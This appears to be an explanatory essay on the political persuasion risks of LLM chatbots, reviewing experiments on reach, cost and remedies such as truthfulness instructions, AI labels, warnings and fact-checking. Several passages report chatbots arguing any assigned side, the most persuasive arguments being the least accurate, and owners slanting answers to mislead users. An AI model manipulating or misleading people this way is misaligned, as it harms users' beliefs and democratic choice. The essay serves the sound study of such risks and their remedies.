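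A misleading chatbot can only affect people who use it. In most experiments, researchers pay participants to talk to the chatbot, so the results leave out one of the hardest parts of political persuasion, which is getting people to engage at all. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both whether people engage and how much the chatbot persuades those who do.

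In the first of two survey experiments, Americans either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than ordinary campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

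The researchers then ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation, to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside a survey. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the same share of 130 million American adults responded, and the effect after five weeks were again 5 points, a political campaign would win over about 57,000 people. The true number might be lower, because people may be more willing to respond to a university than to a campaign.

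Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The published version gives $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* The comparison makes chatbots look cheaper than they probably are. The researchers assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that an advertisement would have only 1% of its experimental effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14%. With the median, an advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded.

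*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that conversations with four newer models, all from 2025, raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least, though even Grok beat the video. GPT-4.1 became clearly less persuasive when instructed to rely on information, so the advantage of facts in earlier experiments may not hold for every model and instruction. All the chatbots agreed to argue the side they were given. Refusals like GPT-5.2's therefore offer little protection in ordinary political disputes, where a chatbot can mislead people while arguing for a respectable policy.

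A more persuasive model doesn't make more people answer an advertisement, but many people already use chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates, from a survey taken just after the UK's 2024 election, that as many as 13% of eligible voters may have used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote. This suggests a rough calculation:

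lasting change = immediate effect × share of people reached × share of the effect that persists

The table applies it to three invented scenarios, using the 13-point effect from the tuition experiment and the 5 points that remained. The third scenario assumes that warnings make the chatbot 28% less persuasive.

| Illustrative scenario | Immediate effect (percentage points) | Share reached | Share persisting | People changed per 10,000 |
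|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign advertises its own chatbot | 13 | 0.9% | 38% | 4 |
| The owners of popular chatbots make them argue for one side | 13 | 13% | 38% | 64 |
| The same, after warnings | 9.4 | 13% | 38% | 46 |

By this estimate, the owners of chatbots that people already use could change about 15 times as many minds as an outsider who has to advertise. The larger figure is still less than 1% of voters, though that can decide a close election. It is probably too high for a single company, because the 13% were using various chatbots. It is probably also too high for a US presidential election, where conversations moved opinions of the candidates by only 2 to 4 points out of 100. Hedrih adds that people may see a chatbot as more neutral when they know it is part of a scientific study, so scepticism could make it less persuasive in real life.

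The calculation could also be too low because it counts only one conversation, and someone who uses the same chatbot every day might hear its argument many times. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, note that this research relies heavily on short-term attitude change in trials. No experiment described here shows how months of slightly slanted answers would affect people's beliefs.

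### Which remedies separate true from false

A good remedy should make false arguments less persuasive without doing the same to accurate ones. Few experiments have measured both effects.

| Remedy | Effect on accurate persuasion | Effect on false persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to argue truthfully | Little change | Cut from 11.9 to 4.6 points |
| Telling people the speaker is an AI | None in most experiments, though Ballot and colleagues found a large effect | Not tested separately |
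| Correction straight after the conversation | Not tested | Completely reversed |
| Mild general warning | About 2% lost, which could be chance | Not measured, but many people in Jones's study were misled despite one |
| Partisan warning | 23% to 28% lost | Not tested |

Of these, only the instruction to be truthful was tested on both debunking and promoting a theory in the same experiments, and it clearly affected the two differently. With ordinary GPT-4o, debunking changed beliefs by only 1 point more than promoting a theory did. The instruction widened that gap to 6.4 points. A warning that weakened both effects by 28% would narrow it to 0.7 points.

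Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can leave out an instruction to be truthful. Training the model to be truthful, in a way that users and business customers can't easily switch off, should work better against outsiders who misuse a company's chatbot. It would do little against the company itself, or against someone who retrains an open-source model. Companies and campaigns that want to persuade also have a reason to avoid such training because, as LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports, the most persuasive AI arguments tend to be the least accurate. Truthful models can still mislead people with true statements, so developers would have to test whether people come away with an accurate overall impression, as well as whether each sentence is true.

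Labelling a chatbot as AI doesn't help people tell accurate chatbots from misleading ones, because both would carry the same label. In the tuition experiment, Claude was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI. Disclosing who instructed the chatbot and what they told it to argue might be more useful. However, Orchinik and Rand found that adding the chatbot's assigned side to their warning about manipulation had no detectable extra effect. A chatbot built to debunk myths would also have to make the same kind of disclosure as one built to spread them.

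A good fact-checker corrects only false claims, but someone has to know what the chatbot wrote, and private conversations leave no public post to check. The company that runs the chatbot has the transcripts, but it is the least likely to send out corrections if it is the one misleading users. Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions and publish its errors, as the Pennsylvania researchers did with measles, although this finds only errors in the answers they get.

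Partisan warnings are a poor remedy because they work whether or not the accusation is true, as DiGiuseppe and Robison showed by testing opposite accusations. It is unclear whether Orchinik and Rand's blunter general warning would weaken false arguments more than true ones, since they tested it on political questions that mostly have no correct answer. Researchers could find out by giving people that warning before both kinds of conversation in Costello's design.

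Warnings might become more selective if they told people how accurate a given chatbot had been on a given subject. The feedback in Jones's experiments did this one answer at a time, and participants learned to follow the good adviser three times as often as the bad one. An independent organization could publish similar records for vaccine questions, where experts can check most answers. This would be much harder for disputed political claims, because the people who most need the record may not accept anyone's judgment of which answers were right.
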